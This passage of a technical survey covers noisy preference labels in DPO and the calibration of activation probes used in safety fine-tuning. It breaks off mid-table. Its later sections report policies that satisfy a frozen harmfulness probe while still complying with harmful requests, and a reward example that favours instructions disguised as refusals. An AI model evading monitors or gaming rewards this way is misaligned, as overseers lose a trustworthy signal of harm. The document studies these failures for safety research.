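The rescaled margins are therefore stable in size but not calibrated. Cho and colleagues say that their three shares are not calibrated probabilities. In their ablation, removing standardization lowered performance by only 1.5 points, but they trained for a single pass through the data, which gives the margins less time to grow.

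### How much one label can reveal

There is a limit to how well any method can identify flipped labels, even if it knows people's preferences exactly. Let d be the true difference in reward between two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the better response with probability sigmoid(|d|). An annotator who picks the other one may have made a mistake, or may belong to the minority who really prefer it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the lowest possible error rate in deciding which is

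1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

A flip rate of 50% is a demanding assumption. The last column of this table uses a rate of 10% instead and gives the chance that a label is reversed when it goes against the majority preference:

| True difference d | People who prefer the better response | Lowest error rate | Chance that a contrary label is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 23% |
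| 2 | 88% | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 94% |

At a difference of 2, reversing every contrary label would do more harm than good, because 55% of those labels were never flipped. In general, a contrary label is more likely to have been flipped than not only if |d| is above log((1 − e)/e), where d is the difference and e is the flip rate. For e = 0.1, this threshold is 2.2. The threshold rises as flips become rarer, so a method should then require a stronger contradiction before it reverses a label.

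Finding *every* flipped label is much harder still. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs, all the differences would have to be about 10 just to reduce the expected number of errors to one.

A calibrated probe can't overcome this limit by predicting people's preferences better, because the limit applies even when those preferences are known exactly. More information about the label itself would help, such as a second annotator's judgement of the same pair or a record of how carefully the first annotator worked. A developer could collect second labels only for close pairs, where a single label is least informative.

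Flipped labels on close pairs also weaken the preferences the policy learns. Clear pairs show which kinds of response people prefer, but their labels are nearly the same whether the preference is strong or very strong, so the policy can learn its strength only from close pairs, where labels vary. A method that can't separate flips from honest disagreement on those pairs will underestimate that strength. In safety data, the close pairs may be the borderline requests where a developer most needs the policy to be accurate.

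### A test with random flips

The fullest comparison of these losses comes from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, reversed up to 30% of the labels at random, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Conservative and robust DPO were given the true flip rate. A reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of ordinary DPO trained without added flips, so 50% means equally good:

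| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovers about a third of the loss at a flip rate of 30%, and conservative DPO makes matters worse. The second result fits the calculation above, in which conservative DPO shrinks preferences twice without changing their order. At 30% flips, conservative DPO ranked clean test pairs correctly 66.9% of the time, more often than any other method, but it produced the worst answers.

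PLC-DPO and RW-DPO seem immune to flipped labels only after two passes through the data. After one pass, raising the flip rate from 0% to 30% lowered RW-DPO's win rate from 48.8% to 31.6% and PLC-DPO's from 48.5% to 32.6%.

Finding wrong labels probably doesn't explain the high win rates either. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. At a flip rate of 10%, three quarters of the pairs it down-weighted had correct labels. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. With 20% of pairs flipped, those pairs received 20% of the correction.

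Both also beat DPO without added flips, by as much as 11 points after a single pass. UltraFeedback already contains wrong labels, so some of this gain could come from correcting them. The gain could also arise because discounting contradicted pairs lets the other margins grow, which moves the policy further from its starting point. More training helped in this experiment, raising ordinary DPO's win rate from 37.8% after one pass to 50% after two. A policy that moves further in the same number of steps might therefore score higher even if the method never found a wrong label.

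Cho and colleagues report better detection for their own method. With 20% of labels flipped, the share PLC-DPO assigned to "reversed" separated flipped pairs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.731. The average share was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. The results may disagree because Cho and colleagues accumulated the shares over training, whereas the RW-DPO researchers recomputed them from the final policy. By then the policy had trained on every wrong label twice and may have learned to fit many of them.

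The AUROC of 0.731 comes from a test of whether PLC-DPO could reinforce a policy's early mistakes by reversing the labels that contradict them. Cho and colleagues delayed the correction until 30% of the way through training instead of 7%, which gave the policy longer to learn from the recorded labels. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.734, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. The first fifth of training contributed only 1.9% of the total correction. Early mistakes therefore don't seem to have driven the results when the flips were random.

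In another check, the "reversed" share predicted where a separate reward model would disagree with UltraFeedback's original labels, with an AUROC of 0.779. This reward model belongs to the same family as the one that judged the policies' answers. If PLC-DPO changes labels towards that model's preferences, its win rate will rise whether or not the original labels were wrong. PLC-DPO still had an advantage over DPO when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, winning 57% of 200 comparisons on one benchmark and 61% of 80 on another.

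### Do random flips resemble a probe's mistakes?

Random label flips are the easiest errors to correct using a policy's margins. They affect similar pairs in both directions, so the policy can still learn the right preference from the majority and then contradict the wrong labels. A probe is more likely to make the same mistake across a whole group of similar responses, such as polite answers that contain dangerous instructions. If the probe helps to set the labels, or annotators make the same mistake, the policy learns the same wrong preference from all the wrong labels in that group.

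*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compared the two kinds of error in simulations. The true preference was a direction in a space of features, and each method was scored by the angle between that direction and the one it learned. When the label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the features had a skewed distribution, ordinary DPO was off by 34 degrees on average, RW-DPO by 32, and training on the correct labels by only 9. RW-DPO estimated the strength of preferences much better than DPO but barely improved the direction. At a flip rate of 40%, no method recovered the direction.

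They also describe a case in which their method fails completely. Suppose annotators consistently follow a slightly wrong rule, so their labels are wrong exactly where it disagrees with the right one. DPO learns the wrong rule because it fits the recorded labels, and RW-DPO starts from the resulting policy and stays close to it. The margins don't reveal the problem, because the policy agrees with the labels.

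PLC-DPO showed a related weakness when Cho and colleagues flipped pairs they describe as hard. With 5% of labels flipped, the average "reversed" share was 0.07 for the flipped pairs and 0.28 for the others, an AUROC of 0.293. This is far worse than chance, because PLC-DPO treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the rest. The policy may already have favoured the worse response in those pairs, so that reversing the labels made them agree with it. The AUROC rose to 0.493 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.592 at 30%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors.

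Real annotation errors probably fall between these extremes. PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO when trained on HH-RLHF, whose labels are naturally noisy. On two cleaner datasets it won 50.0% and 50.9%. The gain on noisy human labels is useful, but smaller than the gain in the test with 20% random flips.

A probe that reads the policy's own activations may share the policy's mistakes. A correction based on both would then count one mistake as two pieces of evidence. A more relevant test than flipping labels at random would use a hand-checked sample to find the kinds of response on which the probe is confidently wrong, then flip the training labels for those kinds. FA-DPO could correct such labels if the developer gave it features that identify the affected responses. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO could do so only if the policy had learned the right preference from other data.

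## What changes as the policy moves away from the probe's data?

A probe's calibration holds for one mixture of responses and one version of the model, and training can change both. The policy may write different text, such as role-play where it used to refuse outright, and the share of harmful responses may fall. The same text may also produce different activations in the changed model. If training reinforces responses because they scored well, a growing share of the good scores may be wrong. Each change distorts the scores differently, and correcting for one can worsen the distortion from another.

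### Different text

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For a policy in training, this means the policy writes some kinds of text more often and others less, but any given text is as harmful as before.

A probe would stay calibrated under covariate shift if it gave every response its true probability of harm, but real probes are at best right on average over the responses that share a score. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to equal numbers of threats and pieces of medical advice, and 90% of the threats and 50% of the medical advice are harmful. The score is calibrated because 70% of these responses are harmful overall. If the policy later writes nine pieces of medical advice for every threat, only 54% of the responses that score 0.7 will be harmful.

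Importance weighting can repair this. When refitting the probe or its Platt scaling on the old labelled responses, the developer gives each response x the weight

P_new(x) / P_old(x)

These weights apply to the probe's training data, not the policy's. Multiplying P_old(x) by the weight P_new(x)/P_old(x) gives P_new(x), so the weighted average over the old responses equals the plain average over the new ones. In the example, threats get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and medical advice gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the weighted share of harmful responses is the correct 54%.

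The ratio is defined only for kinds of response that appear in the old data. If those data contain no role-play, no weighting can show how often role-play is harmful. Having very few examples is nearly as bad. Suppose 2% of 1,000 labelled responses are role-play, but role-play now makes up 60% of the policy's responses. The 20 role-play examples get a weight of 30 each and the rest get about 0.41, so the effective sample size is 55.

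A language model can compute the probability of any response, so for a fixed set of prompts we can calculate the ratio exactly as π_new/π_old. But this ratio is a product over all the tokens in the response. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the logarithm of the full ratio has a variance of 8 over 200 tokens. This shrinks the effective sample size by a factor of about e⁸, from ten thousand labelled responses to about three.

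Training a classifier to tell old responses from new ones takes less compute. With equal numbers of each, a response that the classifier labels new with probability c has a new-to-old likelihood ratio of c/(1 − c). An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and an AUROC near 1 means they barely overlap. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used such a classifier to compare the prompts for training a policy with those for evaluating it. It also sorted the prompts by type of harm. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the evaluation prompts.

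Labels for safety detectors rarely cover all the unsafe cases that arise in use, according to *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026). When cases are missing, the developer needs new labels, though perhaps not many. In that study, a detector's AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model, and rose to at least 0.96 after calibration on 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data.

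### A different base rate

If safety training works, the share of harmful responses falls, and a probe fit when harm was common gives scores that are too high. Bayes' rule supplies the correction, provided that harmful responses still look like the old harmful ones and harmless responses like the old harmless ones. The odds of harm for a response x are

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

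By assumption, the first factor on the right hasn't changed. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. Therefore

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If a probe is fit on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the prior odds of harm are 1, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. If only 5% of responses are now harmful, the prior odds fall to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The new odds are 9 × 1/19 = 9/19, a probability of about 0.32.

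Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the probe gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones, and a score of 0.1 to the rest. If 50 out of 1,000 responses are harmful, 45 of those score 0.9, and so do 95 of the 950 harmless ones. So 45 of the 140 responses that score 0.9 are harmful, or 32%.

On the logit scale, the correction adds the same constant to every score, here −log 19, or −2.9. If a pair's weight depends on the difference between its two logits, the constant cancels and the base rate doesn't affect the weight. Under the gap rule, however, the wireless pair's weight falls from 0.70 to 0.18 and the borderline pair's from 0.10 to 0.02, so the first now counts nearly ten times as much as the second, up from seven. If the base rate rises instead, uncorrected scores become too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through an example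 with a safety classifier in which the unsafe share rises to 35%.

The new base rate is usually unknown. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) showed how to estimate it from unlabelled data. The procedure corrects every score using the current estimate of the base rate, takes the mean of the corrected scores as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. For the 1,000 responses above, the estimate starts at 50%, moves to 21%, 12% and 9%, and eventually settles at the true 5%. In a test on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a network on balanced classes and applied it where 10% of cases were positive. The procedure estimated 14.7%, and correcting the outputs with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true rate.

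The procedure treats every change in the scores as a change in the base rate. Suppose the policy starts to discuss dangerous topics harmlessly, so that the share of its harmless responses scoring 0.9 rises from 10% to 20%. If 5% of responses are still harmful, the procedure estimates a base rate of 17%. It then corrects a score of 0.9 to 0.65, although the true probability of harm is 0.19.

Even a known change in the base rate doesn't always call for a correction. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a language model's answers to trivia questions were correct. The model, Qwen3-14B, got 73% of them right, and the probe's ECE was 0.015. On a second set of factual questions, the model got only 27% right, but the ECE was still 0.014, because the probe's scores were already lower on these harder questions, in line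 with the drop in accuracy. Applying the base-rate correction would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.12, although about half of the answers with that score are right.

The base rate doesn't explain the same probe's failure on a set of mathematics problems either. The probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. Its Brier score on the trivia questions implies that correct answers scored about 0.89 on average and wrong ones about 0.30. If those averages held on the mathematics problems, where 94% of answers were correct, the mean score would be 0.86, and the higher base rate alone would produce an ECE of only about 0.09. Most of the error must come from how the probe scored mathematical text.

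*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) directly tested correcting a classifier's probabilities for each agent's true success rate, though the classifier read the agents' actions and their results, not their activations. It predicted whether coding agents it hadn't trained on would succeed. For GPT-5-mini, its confident predictions of success were too high by 0.186 on average, and the correction reduced this only to 0.142. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the error in confident predictions of failure from 0.111 to 0.105. Over all agents, the error in failure predictions fell from 0.106 to 0.042, but nearly all of that drop came from one agent whose runs all succeeded, for which the correction sets the probability of failure to zero.

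A developer therefore needs some labels from the new data to tell whether the base rate, the text or both have changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports this problem in its own tests. The shifted data were mostly harmful and the reference data harmless, so the alarms responded to the mix of classes as well as to the wording.

### The same text with different activations

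Fine-tuning changes the activations that a given text produces. If they move from h to h′, the logit of a frozen probe changes by w·(h′ − h), so only movement along the probe's weight vector w changes the score.

If the probe's logits shift by the same amount for every text, the ranking stays the same but the confidence scores change. Suppose every logit falls by 1.5. In the wireless example, the instructions drop from 0.82 to 0.50 and the refusal from 0.12 to 0.03, so the pair's weight under the gap rule falls from 0.70 to 0.47. AUROC would stay the same because it depends only on the ranking. If the shift differs from text to text, the ranking can get worse too.

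*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found a pattern close to the first case. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests, then applied them unchanged to two later versions of each model, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning and one tuned for chat. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03. On OR-Bench, the probes scored 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts above 0.5 in the base models, and 38–68% in the versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Fine-tuning can also damage the ranking, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found for several safety probes.

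Confidence can stay high when a probe stops working. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added random noise to the activations fed to a toxicity classifier. Accuracy fell to 52%, about chance, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The noise pushes logits across zero in both directions without reducing their average magnitude.

This experiment is a poor guide to how much a model can be fine-tuned before a probe becomes unreliable. The researchers describe noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 as a drift of about one degree, but that is the standard deviation on each of 896 coordinates. Across all of them, the noise has a length of about 0.6, which turns an activation of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The noise was also random for each text, whereas fine-tuning tends to shift the activations of similar texts in similar ways.

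### Responses that training favours because of their scores

Discarding low-scoring responses doesn't by itself spoil calibration. If 90% of the responses that score 0.9 are positive, that remains true after discarding everything below 0.8. Calibration gets worse when training pushes towards ever higher scores, because it then favours responses whose scores are slightly too high.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to dangerous requests, and a probe scores how safe each one is:

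| Kind of response | Number | Safety score | Really safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 450 | 0.90 | All |
| Instructions disguised as refusals | 50 | 0.95 | None |
| Open instructions | 500 | 0.10 | 10% |

A reliability diagram with ten bins shows no problem, since the top bin has a mean score of 0.905 and 90% of its responses are safe. If the score is then used as a reward with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β), as described for DPO. With β = 0.02, the open instructions almost disappear, and the ratio of disguised instructions to refusals grows by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. The mean score rises to 0.93, but only 42% of responses are safe.

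A confidence weight creates less of this pressure than a reward does, because the recorded labels still determine which response the policy moves towards. But DPO compares responses to the same prompt, and a probe may be much worse at ranking those than its overall AUROC suggests. Xi and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and picked the one with the highest probe score. This method did about as well as taking the most common answer, and far worse than picking a correct answer whenever the sample contained one. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65, because the probe mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't.

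The probe also missed confident misconceptions. On multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, the mean probe score was 0.67. Training that favoured high scores would reinforce many of those answers. Xi and colleagues didn't use the scores as rewards, so their results don't show how quickly a policy would exploit this weakness.

### Calibration under shift in experiments

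In the standard early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues corrupted test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of severity. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, fit on undistorted images, gave a low ECE under mild distortion but did much worse than other methods under severe distortion. On advertising data with scrambled features, it gave a worse Brier score than no scaling. Averaging several independently trained networks worked best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

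Those networks were small by current standards. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real changes in data, such as new hospital scanners, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on the original data.

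A temperature fit before the shift can still make confidence scores less trustworthy after it. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fit temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. Expected calibration error didn't improve consistently, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings. The temperatures were below 1, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1 whether or not the predictions are right.

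Studies of language models agree that calibration travels a short distance but often not a long one:

- *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes held up reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics.
- In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one calibrator did well on familiar data but worse than the model's raw token probabilities after a change of mathematics dataset.
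- *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a DPO-trained model, Mistral-7B, was overconfident on unfamiliar data, and that temperature scaling only partly corrected it.

Only the first of these results concerns probes. A test by Tsatsos, which changed the text but not the model, shows most clearly how large the problem is for safety probes. He set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, the same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts, because they got lower scores. Weights based on those scores would give the toxic OR-Bench prompts too little influence.

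### Which training set-ups are exposed

How much of this matters depends on which responses the probe scores and which model supplies the activations:

| Set-up | Different text | Different base rate | Different activations | Selection by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, scored once | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed data, re-scored with the current policy's activations | No | No | Yes | Only if gradients pass through the weight |
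| New responses, scored by a frozen copy of the original model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if scores affect training |
| New responses, scored on the policy's own activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through text and activations |

The table covers changes that occur during training. A weight that the developer computes once on fixed data can't drift. For example i, it is

wᵢ = g(probe(h₀(xᵢ)))

where xᵢ is the text, h₀ gives the original model's activations, and g is the weighting rule. None of these depends on the policy's current parameters, so the weight is the same at the last step as at the first. What the weight is supposed to estimate doesn't change either, because nothing the policy learns can affect whether an annotator labelled a pair correctly last year. The calibration error on the dataset therefore stays constant throughout training.

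When the fine-tuning data are fixed, the error in the probe's scores stays the same throughout training, but it can be large from the start. For example, if a probe calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses scores a public dataset in which 5% of responses are harmful, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 0.32 probability of harm. The developer can measure this error on a labelled sample before training and correct it once. However, as the policy changes, the fixed data become less representative of what it writes.

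Re-scoring fixed data on the policy's own activations loses this stability and adds no new text. *Antibody* takes a similar risk because its weights also come from the model being trained. Re-scoring makes sense only if the changed model represents harm better than the original did.

A frozen copy gives the same text the same score at every step, but the policy's new responses may be unlike anything in the probe's training data. The small annotator in CW-PO had this problem with responses the policy generated during training.

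When the probe scores new responses on the policy's own activations, a falling harmfulness score is hard to interpret. The policy may have become safer, it may have moved to harmful text that the probe scores too low, or its activations may have shifted along w. Running the frozen copy on the same responses isolates the last possibility, since any difference between the two scores must come from the activations. Telling the first two possibilities apart requires labeling some of the new responses.

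## Do probe scores survive fine-tuning, and does refitting help?

A frozen probe usually still ranks examples well after fine-tuning, but its scores often shift. Refitting it on the changed model recovers between about half and nearly all of what it lost. The frozen probe does much worse when training directly pushes its score down. The studies cover ranking, accuracy or behaviour, but none reports how well calibrated a probe was after training, and confidence weights depend on calibration.

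A frozen probe keeps the w and b it had before fine-tuning. To refit a probe, a developer runs the same labelled examples through the changed model and fits a new w and b to the new activations.

### Training that has nothing to do with the probe

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) compared the two kinds of probe as a model learned to write code. Each test prompt assigns tasks to several named items, adds distracting text, and ends with a question about one item's task. Each probe reads the activations at the end of the question and picks a task from a fixed list. The researchers applied the probes to public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, saved during 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

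The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest of the loss may reflect information that the model lost or that a linear probe could no longer read. Another measurement on the same training run showed no trend in the refitted probe's accuracy, so its decline is less certain than the frozen probe's.

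This test is only indirect evidence about safety weighting, because it covers recall of facts from the prompt in one model and one training run. It also reports accuracy, which, like AUROC, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Duan tested safety probes on two chat models after many kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. After quantization, a frozen probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 2% of tests. After LoRA fine-tuning it did so in 43%, and about one probe in seven ended below 0.70. The results also varied by subject (the figures cover all updates, including quantization):

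| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change | Share of tests with a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes prompts | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Prompts a model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

The harmfulness probe got worse mainly after fine-tuning for safety, which is when a developer would use it to set weights. A small change in AUROC can also hide a larger change among the highest scores. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the median share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged fell by ten percentage points.

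Retraining the probe on the updated model's activations restored a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 tests. Duan also tried leaving the probe unchanged and mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, using unlabelled text that both versions of the model had processed. With this method, all 111 cases that needed repair regained at least half of the lost AUROC, the threshold for counting a case as repaired. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

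Nearly all of these tests scored prompts. In a small check with 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts. Weights for safety fine-tuning usually depend on responses, so the results for prompts may be too optimistic.

In the study by Tsatsos, frozen probes kept nearly all their AUROC in distilled and chat-tuned versions of a model, so refitting had less to recover. New probes fit on those versions scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher on XSTest, the source of the training prompts. On OR-Bench, which neither set of probes was trained on, the difference ranged from −0.03 to +0.06. Refitting adapts a probe to new activations, but it can't prepare the probe for kinds of text missing from the labelled examples.

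### Stable rankings with shifted scores

How much a probe's scores shift depends partly on which token it reads. A chat model's input ends with a few template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) placed one set of harmfulness probes at the last token of the user's request and another at the last template token, just before the answer begins. They fit the probes on eight chat models and applied them to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data, such as general instructions and mathematics problems. In 84 of those versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

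The researchers measured the separation d′, which is the difference between the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The table shows the median share of the original separation that remained after fine-tuning:

| Probe | Versions with weaker refusals | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, end of request | 103% | 101% |
| Refitted, end of request | 103% | 102% |
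| Frozen, end of template | 38% | 87% |
| Refitted, end of template | 67% | 95% |

At the end of the template, the frozen probe lost more than half of its separation (d′) in the versions with weaker refusals, and refitting recovered about half of that loss. The old cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, yet AUROC stayed at or above 0.981 in every version. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so cutting d′ from 8 to 3 lowers AUROC only from 1.00 to 0.98.

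The scores also shifted unevenly. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the median position was 0.62 for harmful requests that the fine-tuned models still refused and 0.39 for those they complied with. Suppose that positions 0 and 1 correspond to logits of −4 and 4. A typical harmful request would have scored 0.98 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it would score 0.72 if the model refuses it and 0.29 if the model answers it. A developer who recalculated weights in proportion to these scores would give less weight to the harmful requests that the model now answers than to those it still refuses.

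Probes at the end of the template partly measure whether the model is about to refuse. Even before fine-tuning, they flagged 47–83% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, compared with 1–6% for probes at the end of the request. Safety fine-tuning is meant to change how readily a model refuses, so their scores will probably drift whenever it works. They can also drift early. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, half of the separation was gone after 25 of the 200 training steps. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 percentage points, out of an eventual 22.

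Token position may also explain why Tsatsos found much smaller losses than Duan. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of prompts with no chat template.

The near-perfect results at the end of the request are partly due to easy data, because Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different sources. On requests from other sources, the original models' probes separated harmful from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. In the versions of the models with weaker refusals, the frozen probe kept 84% of its separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template.

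Deliberately harmful training shifts the scores further. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which removed nearly all of their refusals. The frozen probes still had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.995, but their accuracy at the old cut-off was 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests. Accuracy was lowest where the average score had moved furthest.

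The researchers then reset the cut-off using only harmless prompts, and accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so labelling every prompt harmful would have been 67% accurate. The new cut-off fixed some probes but left others less accurate than this baseline. Probes also separated the same prompts almost as well in three base models without safety training, with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944. Lee and colleagues conclude that the surviving ranking comes from pretraining, which would explain why fine-tuning rarely removes it.

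### Probes as rewards

*Features as Rewards* trained a policy to earn high probe scores, but calculated those scores on a frozen copy of the original model. After the first two of its four probes flag a claim as hallucinated, the policy chooses whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short reply. The retraction or correction probe then scores the reply. The reward is that score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the reply is readable and on topic.

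The reward probes use the frozen copy's activations as it processes the policy's text. Because the policy's own activations aren't used to calculate the reward, it can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. Computing rewards this way for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web search.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the policy making fewer mistakes unaided, and the rest came from flagging claims and handling them while the model was in use.

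After training, the researchers tested whether the reward probes also worked on the policy's own activations. The policy wrote 32 replies for each flagged claim. The researchers used a majority vote to choose between retracting and correcting, then picked the reply of that type with the highest probe score. The policy fixed or retracted essentially the same share of hallucinations whether the activations came from the frozen copy or from the policy.

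This is good evidence that the ranking survived, although it comes from a single training run. We can learn little from it about the size of the scores, because choosing the best of 32 replies depends only on which one scores highest.

When the system was in use, the probe that flags hallucinations ran on the policy's activations. At a threshold of 0.7, its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.56 when corrections went straight into the answer, compared with 0.88 and 0.61 when they didn't. Most of the flagged claims were therefore hallucinated, but the probe missed about four in ten hallucinations. Its AUROC had been 0.94 in validation, but in this test the activations came from the trained policy, and a probe instead of Gemini marked where each claim began and ended. The study doesn't report precision or recall for the original model on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the error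 came from fine-tuning.

These figures also don't show whether the scores were still calibrated. If the scores were calibrated, precision would equal the mean score of the flagged claims, which must lie between 0.7 and 1. A precision of 0.85 is in that range, but a probe that gave every flagged claim a score of 0.99 could also have a precision of 0.85.

### Probes as penalties

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is the main study of training a policy directly against a probe. For harmfulness, the researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusals. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. At each training step, the policy answers eight prompts meant to draw out the unwanted behaviour and eight ordinary ones, and the probe gives every token of the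 answers a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful or dishonest. The loss is

loss = mean of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum used to calculate the mean, and a token with a score below −1 adds nothing. The researchers calculate the KL penalty on ordinary conversations. The gradient passes through the probe into the policy's activations, unlike in *Features as Rewards*.

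The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe:

- **Frozen:** the same probe stays in place throughout.
- **Continuously updated:** after each change to the policy, the probe resumes training from its current parameters.
- **Retrained:** after each change to the policy, the researchers discard the probe and fit a new one.

The last two use the same 1,500 responses labelled for harmfulness. The current policy processes them again at every training step, for a total of about 75,000 responses over 50 steps. The researchers also tried sets of 16 probes, where a set flags a token if any probe in it does.

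A policy can learn to satisfy a probe without changing its behaviour. When the probe was frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates how much harmful help a response gives from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 with every type of probe.

Continuously updated probes substantially reduced harmful compliance, and the models kept at least 95% of their average score on knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following tests. Retrained probes had similar results, so whether the probe is refitted seems to matter more than how. By the end of training, the refitted linear probes had turned up to about 90 degrees from their original direction.

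Honesty also improved on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16. Its general abilities stayed about the same.

The researchers then fit fresh linear probes on the trained models. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, for models trained against a single linear probe:

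| Probe used in training | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
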